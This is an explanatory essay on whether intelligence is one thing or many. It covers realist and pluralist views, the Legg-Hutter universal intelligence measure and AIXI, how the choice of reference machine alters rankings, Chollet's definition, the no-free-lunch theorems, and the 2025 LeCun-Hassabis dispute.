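# Is intelligence one thing or many? Realism and pluralism about cognition

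## The three claims on each side

Intelligence realists hold that intelligence is a single, real process, that science can discover it, and that every system can be ranked by how closely it approaches that process. A "system" here is anything whose intelligence is in question, such as a person, an animal, a species or an AI model. Intelligence pluralists hold that intelligence is many processes, that each belongs to a particular body, environment and history, and that no common standard exists for ranking them.

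Psychologists have argued about whether intelligence is one thing or many since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general factor, g, to explain it. They still haven't agreed on a definition of intelligence. *Intelligence*, an encyclopedia entry by Serpico (2025), mentions surveys of psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists that collected dozens of definitions. AI researchers now disagree about the same question. When a model improves at many tasks at once, some think it is getting closer to one thing called intelligence, while others think it is getting better at many tasks.

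The labels come from Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), whose paper, *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, circulated in November 2025 and appeared in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference, in March 2026. They describe each view as making three claims.

| | Realist | Pluralist |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological: what exists | One universal computational process constitutes intelligence in all systems | Intelligence consists of several incommensurable processes, which are not versions of one process |
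| Epistemological: what science can know | Scientific investigation can discover the universal process | Science can understand each process only within its own ecological and evolutionary context |
| Methodological: what researchers can compare | Researchers can meaningfully rank systems by how well they approximate the universal process | Comparing the intelligence of different systems is impossible or meaningless, because no universal standard exists |

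"Incommensurable" means having no common measure, which does not by itself rule out every comparison.

The epistemological disagreement is about how to treat context. Realists think an animal's habitat and body obscure the underlying process, so a good experiment strips them out. Pluralists think habitat and body are part of the process, and that without them an experiment has nothing left to study. This doesn't make pluralists sceptics about science. They are happy to model an ant's navigation or a person's planning mathematically, but they deny that all such models reduce to one.

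The pluralist's case against ranking depends heavily on that point. If a system's intelligence is a set of solutions to the problems of its own environment, then a fair comparison must include that environment, and each pair of agent and environment matches only itself. Oldenburg and colleagues conclude that we would end up comparing the system with itself. This argument works only if nothing smaller than the whole pair can be compared. Most experimenters assume that something smaller can be, since they hold one piece of the environment fixed, such as a maze or a puzzle box, and vary the animal. A pluralist needs a further argument that this always distorts the result.

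Few researchers explicitly place themselves in either camp. Oldenburg and colleagues infer positions from the tests people design and how they interpret the results, and they describe these positions as a spectrum. They say they did not invent the distinction, and older versions are easy to find. Arthur Jensen, the psychologist who did most to defend g in the late twentieth century, treated it as a property of the brain. Howard Gardner argued in 1983 that people have several separate intelligences, including musical and bodily ones. Gerd Gigerenzer argues in his work on "ecological rationality" that a rule of thumb is good or bad only relative to the environment in which someone uses it. Enactivists go further and locate cognition in a living body's interactions with its surroundings rather than in a procedure inside the head.

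Gardner, Gigerenzer and the enactivists are unlikely allies. Gardner's intelligences are faculties that all humans share, and psychologists could rank people on each one without contradicting his theory. He rejects the "one" in the realist's first claim but does not clearly accept the pluralist's other two claims.

### Whether intelligence is real, and whether it is one thing

As Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, "realism" here covers both whether intelligence is a real phenomenon and whether it is a single capacity. They grant that these questions are separable, but join them because the two views tend to be held together in AI research, where people who talk of a universal intelligence algorithm presuppose that the algorithm is real. However, someone can think intelligence is real without believing in a universal algorithm, and all four combinations of answers have had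 defenders.

Spearman thought intelligence was real and a single thing, and described g as a kind of mental energy. Jensen is the usual modern example of this view, but fits it less neatly. Jensen called g a biological variable that causes the positive correlations between tests in the abstract of *The g Factor* (1998), reprinted in Ingber's *Statistical mechanics of neocortical interactions* (2000). But in the book Jensen also thought it highly probable that g is not a single thing biologically. If every complex test draws on the same two unrelated brain processes, a statistician who analyses the scores will still find one general factor, because no score reflects one process without the other. Jensen (1994) also wanted psychologists to drop the word "intelligence" as "phlogistonlike", after the substance that chemists once believed fire released.

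Gardner holds that there are many intelligences and that they are real. His original list had seven, and he has added only one in over forty years, for skill with the natural world (Gardner, Furuzawa and Stachura 2024, *Who Owns Intelligence?*). A candidate has to meet eight criteria, which range from a basis in the brain to visibility across cultures. According to Serpico, one criterion is that brain damage can impair the ability and leave others intact. Correspondents keep proposing new intelligences (humour, cooking, sex), which Gardner and colleagues call a "parlor game". They can dismiss the proposals this way only if they think there are facts about which intelligences exist.

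One can also accept a single number and deny that any real thing lies behind it. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014), in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, compare g to the Dow Jones, an index that summarises American share prices but does not cause them to change. Their argument depends on mutualism, a theory in which memory, language and other abilities start out separate and strengthen one another as a child develops. If mutualism is right, the correlations between tests need no common cause, and looking for the brain area "for g" is as hopeless as looking for the organ of health. There would also be no best way to build the index. Psychologists would choose whichever version predicts what they care about, and it might include the number of books a person owns.

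Serpico (2018), in *What Kind of Kind Is Intelligence?*, denies both. Two people with quite different abilities can have the same low IQ, one because of an injury, say, and the other because of poor schooling. Serpico doubts that such cases are instances of a single phenomenon, and concludes that we need not treat intelligence as a natural kind, a category that exists in nature independently of how we classify things. Particular components such as working memory might still qualify. Serpico is closer to Gardner than it first seems, since both think that people have many distinct abilities. They disagree partly about whether any of those abilities deserves the name "intelligence".

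Evidence that intelligence is not one thing does not settle whether it is real. Brain damage that destroys language but spares arithmetic is evidence against a single capacity, but it is also some of the best evidence that the separate capacities exist.

### What "the same process" means

The realist's ontological claim is that there is one process in all systems, but whether two systems run the same process depends on how much detail we describe them in. The standard framework for this question is the three levels of description that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished in *Vision* (1982). Marr illustrated the levels with a cash register, and the University of Edinburgh course notes *Marr's Levels of Analysis* explain his example level by level.

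At the computational level, the question is what a machine works out and why that is the right thing to work out. A cash register adds, which suits a shop because the rules of addition match what we expect of a bill: an item that costs nothing leaves the total unchanged, the total is the same however the items are ordered or grouped, and returning an item cancels its price. At the algorithmic level, the question is how the machine adds. It might start with the rightmost digits and carry whenever a column exceeds nine. At the implementation level, the question is which physical parts, such as wires and transistors, carry out those steps.

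A shopkeeper who adds with a pencil, starting from the rightmost column and carrying, is running the same algorithm as the register on very different hardware. A shopkeeper with an abacus, or a computer that works in binary, reaches the same total by different steps. The register and the abacus are therefore doing the same thing at the computational level but not at the two lower levels. All three of Marr's levels describe the same machine, and Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) warn against picturing them as a whole and its parts, as if the register sat at one level and its keys at the next.

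The realist's claim changes from level to level. Nobody thinks that brains and computer chips share an implementation. Oldenburg and colleagues say that realists do not assume identical algorithms either, only that all intelligent behaviour optimises the same abstract objective, something like maximising expected value with limited computing resources, which is a claim at the computational level. Elsewhere in the paper, though, the realist believes in "the universal intelligence algorithm", which sounds like a claim at the algorithmic level and is far harder to defend. When pluralists deny realism, they are often saying that there are many algorithms across species, and perhaps within one.

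Realism and pluralism could both be right if every intelligent system faced the same abstract problem and each solved it in its own way. A thoroughgoing pluralist rejects this compromise and says that outside observers read the "same problem" into unlike creatures. This dispute is about the computational level, so a list of different algorithms does not settle it.

### Four strengths of comparison

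The methodological claim has a similar looseness, because "X is more intelligent than Y" can mean several things that need very different support.

- X is better than Y at one task. A chess program beats a grandmaster at chess. This requires a task that both can attempt and a way of scoring it.
- X and Y have different ability profiles. A profile is a list of scores on several abilities, not combined into one number. Recent versions of the Wechsler test for adults, one of the main IQ tests, report verbal comprehension, perceptual reasoning, working memory and processing speed separately. Two people can differ on all four without either coming out ahead.
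- X is more intelligent than Y overall. Where the profiles cross, somebody has to decide how much each ability counts.
- X is more intelligent than Y by a stated amount. This requires a scale on which the size of a gap means something, as well as an order.

IQ seems to state an amount of intelligence only in a limited sense. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, at 15. As Serpico explains in an encyclopedia entry, the score therefore ranks a person among their peers and is not a universal measure of ability. Someone with an IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above their group's average, which does not mean they are thirty per cent more intelligent than the average person. People, crows and language models have no obvious peer group in common, so this method can't be used to compare them.

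Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, criticize the last two kinds of comparison. They imagine someone sorting all cognitive tasks into types, giving each type a weight and computing a score for a system, perhaps 3.56. Someone else could choose different but equally reasonable weights and get a very different score. They take this as a reason to give up on a single scale of general intelligence, for humans as well as machines. The argument doesn't affect comparisons of profiles or single tasks. It also allows some broad comparisons, since they agree that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure.

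They add that forecasts of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design ever better AI systems, often assume that intelligence can be plotted on the vertical axis of a graph, and therefore that it has a linear order. Forecasts that call the growth exponential need more than an order. If only the order of systems is fixed, anyone can change the spacing of the axis to turn an exponential curve into a straight line without changing that order.

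Oldenburg and colleagues treat overall rankings of intelligence as a sign of realism, and "more intelligent at task T" as a sign of the middle position. Their pluralist rejects comparisons between systems as a category error.

### How the claims come apart

Researchers can rank systems by results when the systems share no process.

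## A single formula for intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) extends this kind of ranking to any system, using a formula that scores the system by its results, whatever goes on inside it. The formula builds on Marcus Hutter's earlier theory of ideal agents. Shane Legg later co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

Legg and Hutter started from ten definitions of intelligence by psychologists and looked for what these had in common. Most describe an individual who has a goal, doesn't fully know their surroundings, and has to learn in order to succeed. They condensed this into the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then gave each part of the phrase a mathematical meaning.

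### Building the measure

The agent is the system whose intelligence we want to measure. An environment is anything that takes the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. A reward is a number that measures how well the agent is doing. Legg and Hutter's example is a game with two coins. In each round the agent guesses how many will land heads, sees the result, and wins a dollar if it guessed right. With fair coins the best policy is to guess "one" every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

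Formally, an agent is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. The definition doesn't specify how the agent arrives at those probabilities, so both a person typing on a keyboard and a computer program can be agents.

The agent's value in an environment is the total reward it can expect to collect there. Which of two agents collects more can depend on how long they run. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the first is ahead by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. Discounting later rewards would settle which agent is better, but someone would have to choose the discount rate. Legg and Hutter avoid that choice by admitting only environments where total reward can never exceed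 1. An agent's value therefore always lies between 0 and 1, and each environment has its own built-in trade-off between early and late rewards.

Legg and Hutter take the "wide range" to be every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a computer program could work out. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what we have seen. When an IQ test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. A fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be marked wrong. Legg and Hutter think that an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations, and they choose the weights so that agents with this preference do better on average.

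The formula measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long string of random coin flips almost always has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string will reproduce it. The complexity of an environment, K(μ), is the length of the shortest program that describes it. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so the definition requires a reference machine, a universal computer chosen to run all the programs.

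Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment of complexity K gets the weight 2^(−K). An agent's universal intelligence is the sum of its values in all environments, each multiplied by its weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, V(π, μ) is its value in the environment μ, and the sum runs over every computable environment μ.

Complexity in this sense differs from difficulty. An intricate environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does is complex but easy, and the formula still assigns it a low weight.

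Legg and Hutter compared a few agents to see whether the scores make sense. An agent that acts at random scores low because it misses even the simplest patterns. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, also scores low, because chess is only one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude learner outscores both by keeping a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation. It would lose every game of chess to Deep Blue, but Legg and Hutter accept this ranking because they wanted to measure generality.

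### The agent at the top of the scale

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had described in 2000. At every step, AIXI considers all computable environments, weighting each by its simplicity and by how well it predicts what has happened so far. It then works through every possible future and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. To confirm that a program is the shortest one, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those never stop running, and no general method can identify which ones. Legg and Hutter note that even if we knew all the complexities, calculating the expected rewards would take an infeasible amount of computation. An ordinary agent's score has the same problem, since it uses the same weights. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An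 Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as computable only in the limit, so a practical test can only estimate it.

Legg and Hutter don't regard this as a fault in a definition. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity, although nobody can check for every regularity. If we defined randomness as passing a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all.

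### How the choice of machine changes the ranking

The reference machine is a more serious problem. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a guessing game. Agent A earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the guessing game, while agent B earns 0.3 and 0.8. On one reference machine, the maze has complexity 1 and the guessing game has complexity 3, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. On another machine, the complexities are reversed.

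| | Agent A | Agent B | Weight on first machine | Weight on second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Guessing game | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Score on first machine | 0.475 | 0.25 | | |
| Score on second machine | 0.2125 | 0.4375 | | |

A is ahead on the first machine and B on the second, although neither agent has changed.

The usual defence of Kolmogorov complexity is the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can imitate any other, given a translating program, or compiler. Switching machines therefore changes every complexity by at most a constant, the length of the compiler. But complexity is in the exponent of each weight. In the example, each complexity changes by only two bits, which multiplies or divides each weight by four, enough to reverse the order. If the constant is ten bits, a weight can grow or shrink by a factor of about a thousand. The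 theorem then guarantees that A stays ahead of B only if A's score was more than about a million times B's, so it is of little use for comparing two capable agents.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the problem is general. They first explain that the constant does little harm in prediction because a predictor sees the right answer each time, so one that starts with odd weights makes a limited number of extra mistakes and then recovers. An agent, however, sees only the consequences of what it does. If its initial weights discourage it from trying something, it may never find out that the weights were wrong.

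Their main construction, the "dogmatic prior", exploits this (a "prior" here is a set of initial weights). It starts with any computable policy, such as "do nothing", and an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. A suitable choice of reference machine gives this environment about half of the total weight. With those weights, AIXI calculates that departing from the policy would probably lose it all future reward, so it does nothing for as long as it expects more than some small amount of reward that way. While it follows the policy, it sees exactly what it would see in a normal environment, so it never gets evidence that departing would be harmless.

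An AIXI built on one reference machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured with another. We can also make an unmodified AIXI score badly by choosing a measure that gives nearly all the weight to an environment where AIXI's first move leads to zero reward forever and any other first move leads to full reward. AIXI then scores almost 0, while agents that make any other first move score almost 1. Any computable policy, including "do nothing", scores very close to the maximum on some reference machine.

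Leike and Hutter also compared agents without weighting the environments. They proved that no agent dominates another across all computable environments, meaning that none does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. Dominance would have given a ranking that holds for any choice of machine. But for every policy there are environments that reward exactly that policy and punish its rivals. So if two agents ever earn different rewards, each does better than the other in some environment. The ranking therefore comes entirely from the weights, and a suitable machine can put either agent ahead.

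"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" (Leike and Hutter, 2015) concludes that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective", which is striking because Hutter is one of the two people the measure is named after. The conclusion is a little stronger than the proofs support. They rely on contrived machines, and they don't show that switching between two ordinary programming languages would change whether a person outscores a random button-pusher. But they do show that anyone who wants a stable ranking has to justify a particular choice of machine.

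### Attempts to rescue the ranking

The obvious remedy is to find a natural reference machine. Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that rankings can change with the machine. They suggested using only very simple machines, and expected but did not prove that the choice among those would matter little for highly intelligent agents. Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily other machines can simulate them, but the calculation has no stable solution. Another proposal requires short compilers to and from some standard machine. Leike and Hutter point out that this only moves the question to the choice of standard. The requirement also rules out little. If the dogmatic machine keeps AIXI obedient whenever the expected reward from obedience exceeds a thousandth of the maximum, it needs only ten extra bits to run programs written for the normal machine.

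Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, proposed removing one bias by allowing negative rewards and requiring that an environment and its mirror image, in which rewards and punishments trade places, have the same complexity. Agents that ignore their rewards then score exactly zero, which seems right. However, given a suitable way of encoding environments, their method can make any reference machine symmetric, so it doesn't tell us which machine to start with. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats symmetry as one possible inherently desirable property of a machine, but describes such properties as elusive. Choosing a machine means choosing a programming language, and it is hard to say what makes one language inherently better than another.

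Alexander and Hutter also suggest that the dependence on the machine may be a feature, reflecting "the existence of many kinds of intelligence". If we want to measure chess intelligence, we can choose a machine on which chess environments have the shortest programs. This keeps the mathematics but concedes much of the pluralist's view, because the single formula would give a different scale for each machine.

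Some critics reject the simplicity weights altogether. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but finds no merit in the appeal to Occam's razor. I think the razor is weakest as a guide to importance. Even if simple hypotheses are more likely to be true, it doesn't follow that success in simple environments is a larger part of being intelligent.

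A different remedy is to shrink the set of environments. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, uses the Legg-Hutter score to describe a continuum from human-level AI to AIXI, but says the score isn't meant literally. For readers who find "all computable tasks" too broad, it suggests counting only tasks of present or future human interest, or giving those tasks extra weight. It adds that a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. A strict limit would also give up universality, since a list of tasks that interest humans is a poor basis for comparing a human with a bat.

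A better-motivated restriction is to leave out environments with irreversible mistakes. Leike and Hutter note that in one large class of environments where an agent can always recover, a sufficiently far-sighted agent of AIXI's type ends up behaving almost optimally, whatever its initial weights. Another way to escape a bad prior is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which extends the theory to worlds with several learning agents, recommends this for AIXI. But one agent that is proven to eventually behave almost optimally has to try actions that, by its own estimate, are probably disastrous. It can meet that guarantee even if it falls into a trap, as long as it then acts as well as possible there. These changes may improve how the agent behaves, but the sum that scores it still needs weights. Changing those weights can still reverse the ranking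 of two agents that both learn to behave well, because they may have earned different rewards while learning.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from agents that collect rewards to agents with almost any preferences over what happens. This answers one complaint about the original theory, that it requires every goal to be expressed as a reward signal, but does not settle the choice of machine.

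*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander 2019) compares agents without giving them numbers. It treats environments as voters, and each votes for whichever agent earns more reward in it, regardless of the margin. In the example above, A and B would get one vote each. Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about elections, implies that with finitely many voters, any method that meets two modest conditions must let a single voter decide. But a single environment is a poor measure of intelligence, because for any agent, there is another that earns the same reward there by blindly repeating the same moves.

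But with infinitely many environments, acceptable methods do exist. Each relies on an ultrafilter, a rule that specifies which sets of environments are large enough to win an election. Alexander proves that any such method yields a proper ranking. For any two agents, either one is ahead or they tie, and if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. But the ranking depends on the environments and the ultrafilter, which he together calls an electorate, and a different electorate can reverse it. Mathematicians have proved that nobody can write down an explicit example of the kind of ultrafilter the method needs, so Alexander has replaced the reference machine with a less tangible choice. He is content with this, and suggests that different electorates "might measure different types of intelligence".

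### Testing people and a program

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) tried to turn the theory into a test that both people and machines could take. An examiner can stop their "anytime" test at any point and still have an estimate. The test replaces the infinite sum with a finite sample of environments, uses a measure of complexity that a computer can calculate, and takes speed into account.

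In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) then tested a simplified version that ignored speed. The player moves around a network of three to nine cells. Two other characters, Good and Evil, move through it in repeating patterns and leave positive and negative rewards in the cells they visit. Nobody tells the player which is which, and the experimenters used neutral symbols for the characters so that people couldn't guess from their appearance. A player who moves at random averages a reward of zero.

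Twenty staff and doctoral students from a university department each played seven games, 350 moves in all. The study compared them with Q-learning, a standard program that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation. The people averaged 0.237 and the program 0.259, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both tended to earn less when Good and Evil followed more complex patterns, especially the program.

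The comparison somewhat favored Q-learning. The experimenters had tuned it by trying 400 combinations of settings on environments of this kind, and the characters' fixed loops suited it. Twenty people is also a small sample, and failing to find a difference doesn't prove that people and Q-learning are equal. Still, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues didn't attribute the result to these flaws alone. They do not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and they concluded that their test was probably not general enough.

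That is a sensible reaction, but they already knew that the people were more intelligent, and they rejected the scale because its results didn't match. Legg and Hutter had left open the opposite conclusion. They wrote that much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, so people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms. Anyone who believes that the formula captures what intelligence is should be willing to accept such a result from a good enough test. If they would always blame the test instead, they are judging intelligence by another standard, presumably one that gives more weight to the things people are good at.

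One possible fix is to choose environments that look more like the world in which intelligence evolved. In 2011, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a "Darwin-Wallace distribution", which *Anytime Universal Intelligence*, the web page of the anYnt project, describes as a more realistic source of environments. This may well produce better tests. It also brings evolutionary history into the measure, where pluralists have always said it belongs.

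### Chollet's alternative

In 2019 François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns instead of how well it performs. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) quotes his definition of intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", relative to priors, experience and generalization difficulty. Priors are what a system knows before it starts to learn, and generalization difficulty is how far the new tasks differ from what it has already encountered.

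The Legg-Hutter score already rewards fast learners to some extent, since an agent that learns slowly loses reward along the way. The two definitions disagree about built-in knowledge. An agent could, for example, choose its actions from a gigantic table that lists a good one for every situation. Legg and Hutter say they don't care whether an agent works like this, as long as it succeeds. For Chollet, such an agent would show little intelligence, because it has everything in advance and acquires no skill.

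To apply his definition, we have to fix four things beforehand.

- The scope of tasks. A system that learns languages quickly and mazes slowly will rank differently depending on which tasks we include.
- The priors. We have to decide what a newborn or an untrained network already knows, and how to credit it.
- The amount of experience. For a language model this might be the text it trained on. For a person we would have to decide whether to count years of looking around, and perhaps the evolution that shaped the brain.
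- The difficulty of generalizing. If we measure this by the length of programs, we need a reference machine again.

These choices are easier to discuss than the choice of a universal computer, because they concern things we can describe and sometimes control. An experimenter can give two systems the same few examples of an unfamiliar puzzle and see which one solves it. But the result compares the systems only within a given scope of tasks, and Chollet grants that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense.

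Goldfeder and colleagues object that a limited kind of generality is a contradiction in terms. This seems to me a complaint about the word "general". A measure of learning efficiency over a stated range of tasks works just as well under another name. They also dismiss the Legg-Hutter definition as infeasible, because no system with finite resources can do well at everything computable. They cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which concern whether one method can be best for every problem. But a scale can rank systems even if none can reach the top.

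### One scale, many processes

Oldenburg and colleagues use AIXI as a leading example of realist thinking. They argue that the theory presupposes that different environments are commensurable and that one policy is best across all of them. They are right about the first presupposition, which enters through the weights. The formula can add success in a maze to success in a guessing game only because somebody has set how much each counts.

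The existence of a best policy is weaker evidence for realism than it looks, because any fixed weighted sum will usually have a highest scorer. The decathlon's scoring tables determine which set of results would be the best possible, but this does not show that sprinting and throwing the discus are a single ability. AIXI's top score also follows from how the measure was designed. Legg and Hutter derived it from an earlier ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to match AIXI's equations.

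A top score isn't enough for a realist, whose central claim is about a shared process, because the formula deliberately ignores process. A proof in Leike and Hutter's paper shows that agents that work very differently can get almost the same score. AIXI weighs up every computable world before it acts. Suppose a table lists, say, its first thousand actions for every course that events could take. An agent that looks up its moves in the table and then repeats one action forever can score almost as well as AIXI, provided that the table is long enough and later rewards count for little.

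Legg and Hutter therefore achieved their aim of defining a scale that applies to any agent and mentions no species or culture, although there is a different scale for each reference machine. This answers pluralists who say that a common scale is impossible to construct, but not those who say that any particular scale is arbitrary. Realists gain a way to rank systems by their results, but no evidence that the systems near the top would have anything in common in how they work.

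## Whether one method can be best everywhere

If a single process lies behind all intelligent behaviour, there may be one best method of learning, which real systems approximate more or less well. The no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s seem to rule out such a method. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) proves that no method of learning from examples beats any other on average over all possible problems. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves the same for search, where the aim is to find the best item in a large collection by checking only some of the items.

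### Three inputs and eight rules

Suppose a hidden rule labels each of three inputs, A, B and C, yes or no. There are eight possible rules. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to guess the label of C. One learner, the copycat, always guesses that C has the same label as B. Another, the contrarian, always guesses the opposite.

| Labels of A and B | Copycat's guess | Contrarian's guess | Who is right if C is yes | Who is right if C is no |
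|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | yes | no | Copycat | Contrarian |
| yes, no | no | yes | Contrarian | Copycat |
| no, yes | yes | no | Copycat | Contrarian |
| no, no | no | yes | Contrarian | Copycat |

Each of them is right under four of the eight rules, and so is every other learner. Whatever the labels of A and B are, two rules still fit, one that labels C yes and one that labels it no, so any guess is right under one of them. There are sixteen ways to turn the labels of A and B into a guess, and all of them average 50%. Larger problems have far more rules, but as long as every rule counts equally, the labels a learner has seen don't help it predict the others.

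Only C counts towards this score. If A and B counted too, someone who remembered their labels and guessed C would average 83%, well ahead of someone who guessed all three. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, point out that most learning theory counts inputs the learner has already seen. Wolpert leaves those inputs out because he wants to measure generalisation rather than memory.

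The search theorem works similarly. An example is searching for the highest point in a landscape by measuring one new spot at a time. Averaged over all possible landscapes, a method that heads uphill does no better than one that heads downhill or picks spots at random. Most possible landscapes are noise, in which the height of one spot doesn't help predict the height of the next.

Wolpert's most striking example compares two ways of choosing between methods. In cross-validation, researchers set aside part of their data, train each candidate method on the rest, and keep the one that best predicts the part they set aside. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one that predicts it worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the two procedures do equally well on new inputs. Wolpert (2020) admits in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that it is hard to imagine a scientist who would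 prefer anti-cross-validation, and hard to construct problems on which it wins. But the theorem implies that there are as many such problems as there are problems on which cross-validation wins, once we weight each by the size of the win.

### Why real problems are different

If every rule for assigning labels is equally likely, then even after a thousand yes labels in a row, the next label is equally likely to be yes or no. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore argue that averaging over all rules equally amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Given that assumption, it isn't surprising that all methods do equally well.

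Wolpert replies that he uses the equal average as a tool and never recommended it as a description of the world. He concludes that a method succeeds to the extent that its assumptions match the problems it is used on. The copycat will do better if rules that give B and C the same label are more common, and the contrarian will do better if they are rarer. Knowing only that real problems are not drawn uniformly doesn't help us choose between the two methods. In a second theorem, Wolpert averages over all the ways that problems could be distributed, and all search methods tie again.

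Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this only replaces one assumption with another, since we now need a reason to count all distributions equally. They think Wolpert has to justify his average before anyone else has to justify a different one. They accept a weaker result that needs no averaging, which is that every method that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well. This shows that no such method is universal, but not that all methods are equally good. For some kinds of prediction, some methods are provably better than others, though none is best.

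The theorems leave open the empirical question of how much the problems we actually meet have in common. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that they have a great deal in common, because real data are usually simple. Like Legg and Hutter, they measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. Labels drawn uniformly at random are almost always incompressible, since at most one string in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string. Real labels compress well, so a learner that prefers simple patterns starts with an advantage on many unrelated problems.

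Goldblum and colleagues tested this with a type of network designed for photographs. The design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related and that a shape means the same thing wherever it appears. They trained the network on tables of data on topics such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turning each row into a small picture with one pixel per column. The order of the columns was arbitrary, so these spatial assumptions were useless. The network still predicted well on new rows, mostly because of its bias towards simple solutions.

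Language models showed a similar bias toward simplicity. When Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas, the probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the formula needed to produce it. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random parameters tended to produce simple, repetitive strings.

Wolpert answers such arguments by saying that a preference for simplicity is one more assumption about which problems are likely, so its success is consistent with the theorems. Goldblum and colleagues would probably agree, since they argue that this one assumption suits a surprisingly wide range of problems. Their evidence is good for problems that people choose to study. But people mostly collect data where they expect to find a pattern, so the evidence is weaker for the world at large, and weaker still for what a bat or an octopus needs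 to learn. A preference for simplicity also doesn't guarantee success. Goldblum and colleagues note that a standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, spends a limited amount of computation on each input. Some very short programs need more than that, so a transformer can't properly learn some simple patterns.

### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 two AI researchers argued publicly about whether human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that our feeling of being general is "simply an illusion". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports both sides.

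Hassabis seems to have used "universal intelligence" to mean success at everything, which AIXI approaches in theory but no physical system can. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from, citing the no-free-lunch theorem. He used "general intelligence" to mean that a system's architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He compared this generality to that of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer that can run any program, and he considers brains and large AI models approximately general in this sense.

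LeCun's main example was chess. He said people are bad at it because they can't hold enough possible sequences of moves in memory to search through them. Hassabis thought it more remarkable that people had invented chess at all, along with science and jumbo jets, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Goldfeder, LeCun and two co-authors developed this side of the argument in February 2026. They claim that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human player ever, is good at chess by human standards but not objectively, since it is no longer particularly hard to write a program that plays much better. They think we overlook this because we can't see our own blind spots.

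The example shows that people's best chess falls well short of what is possible, but not that people can learn only a narrow range of things. A weak player of chess, Go, bridge and poker has a wider range than a program that plays perfect chess and nothing else. It is also odd to call a standard objective if the best available computers set it, because today's best program would then become bad at chess when someone wrote a better one.

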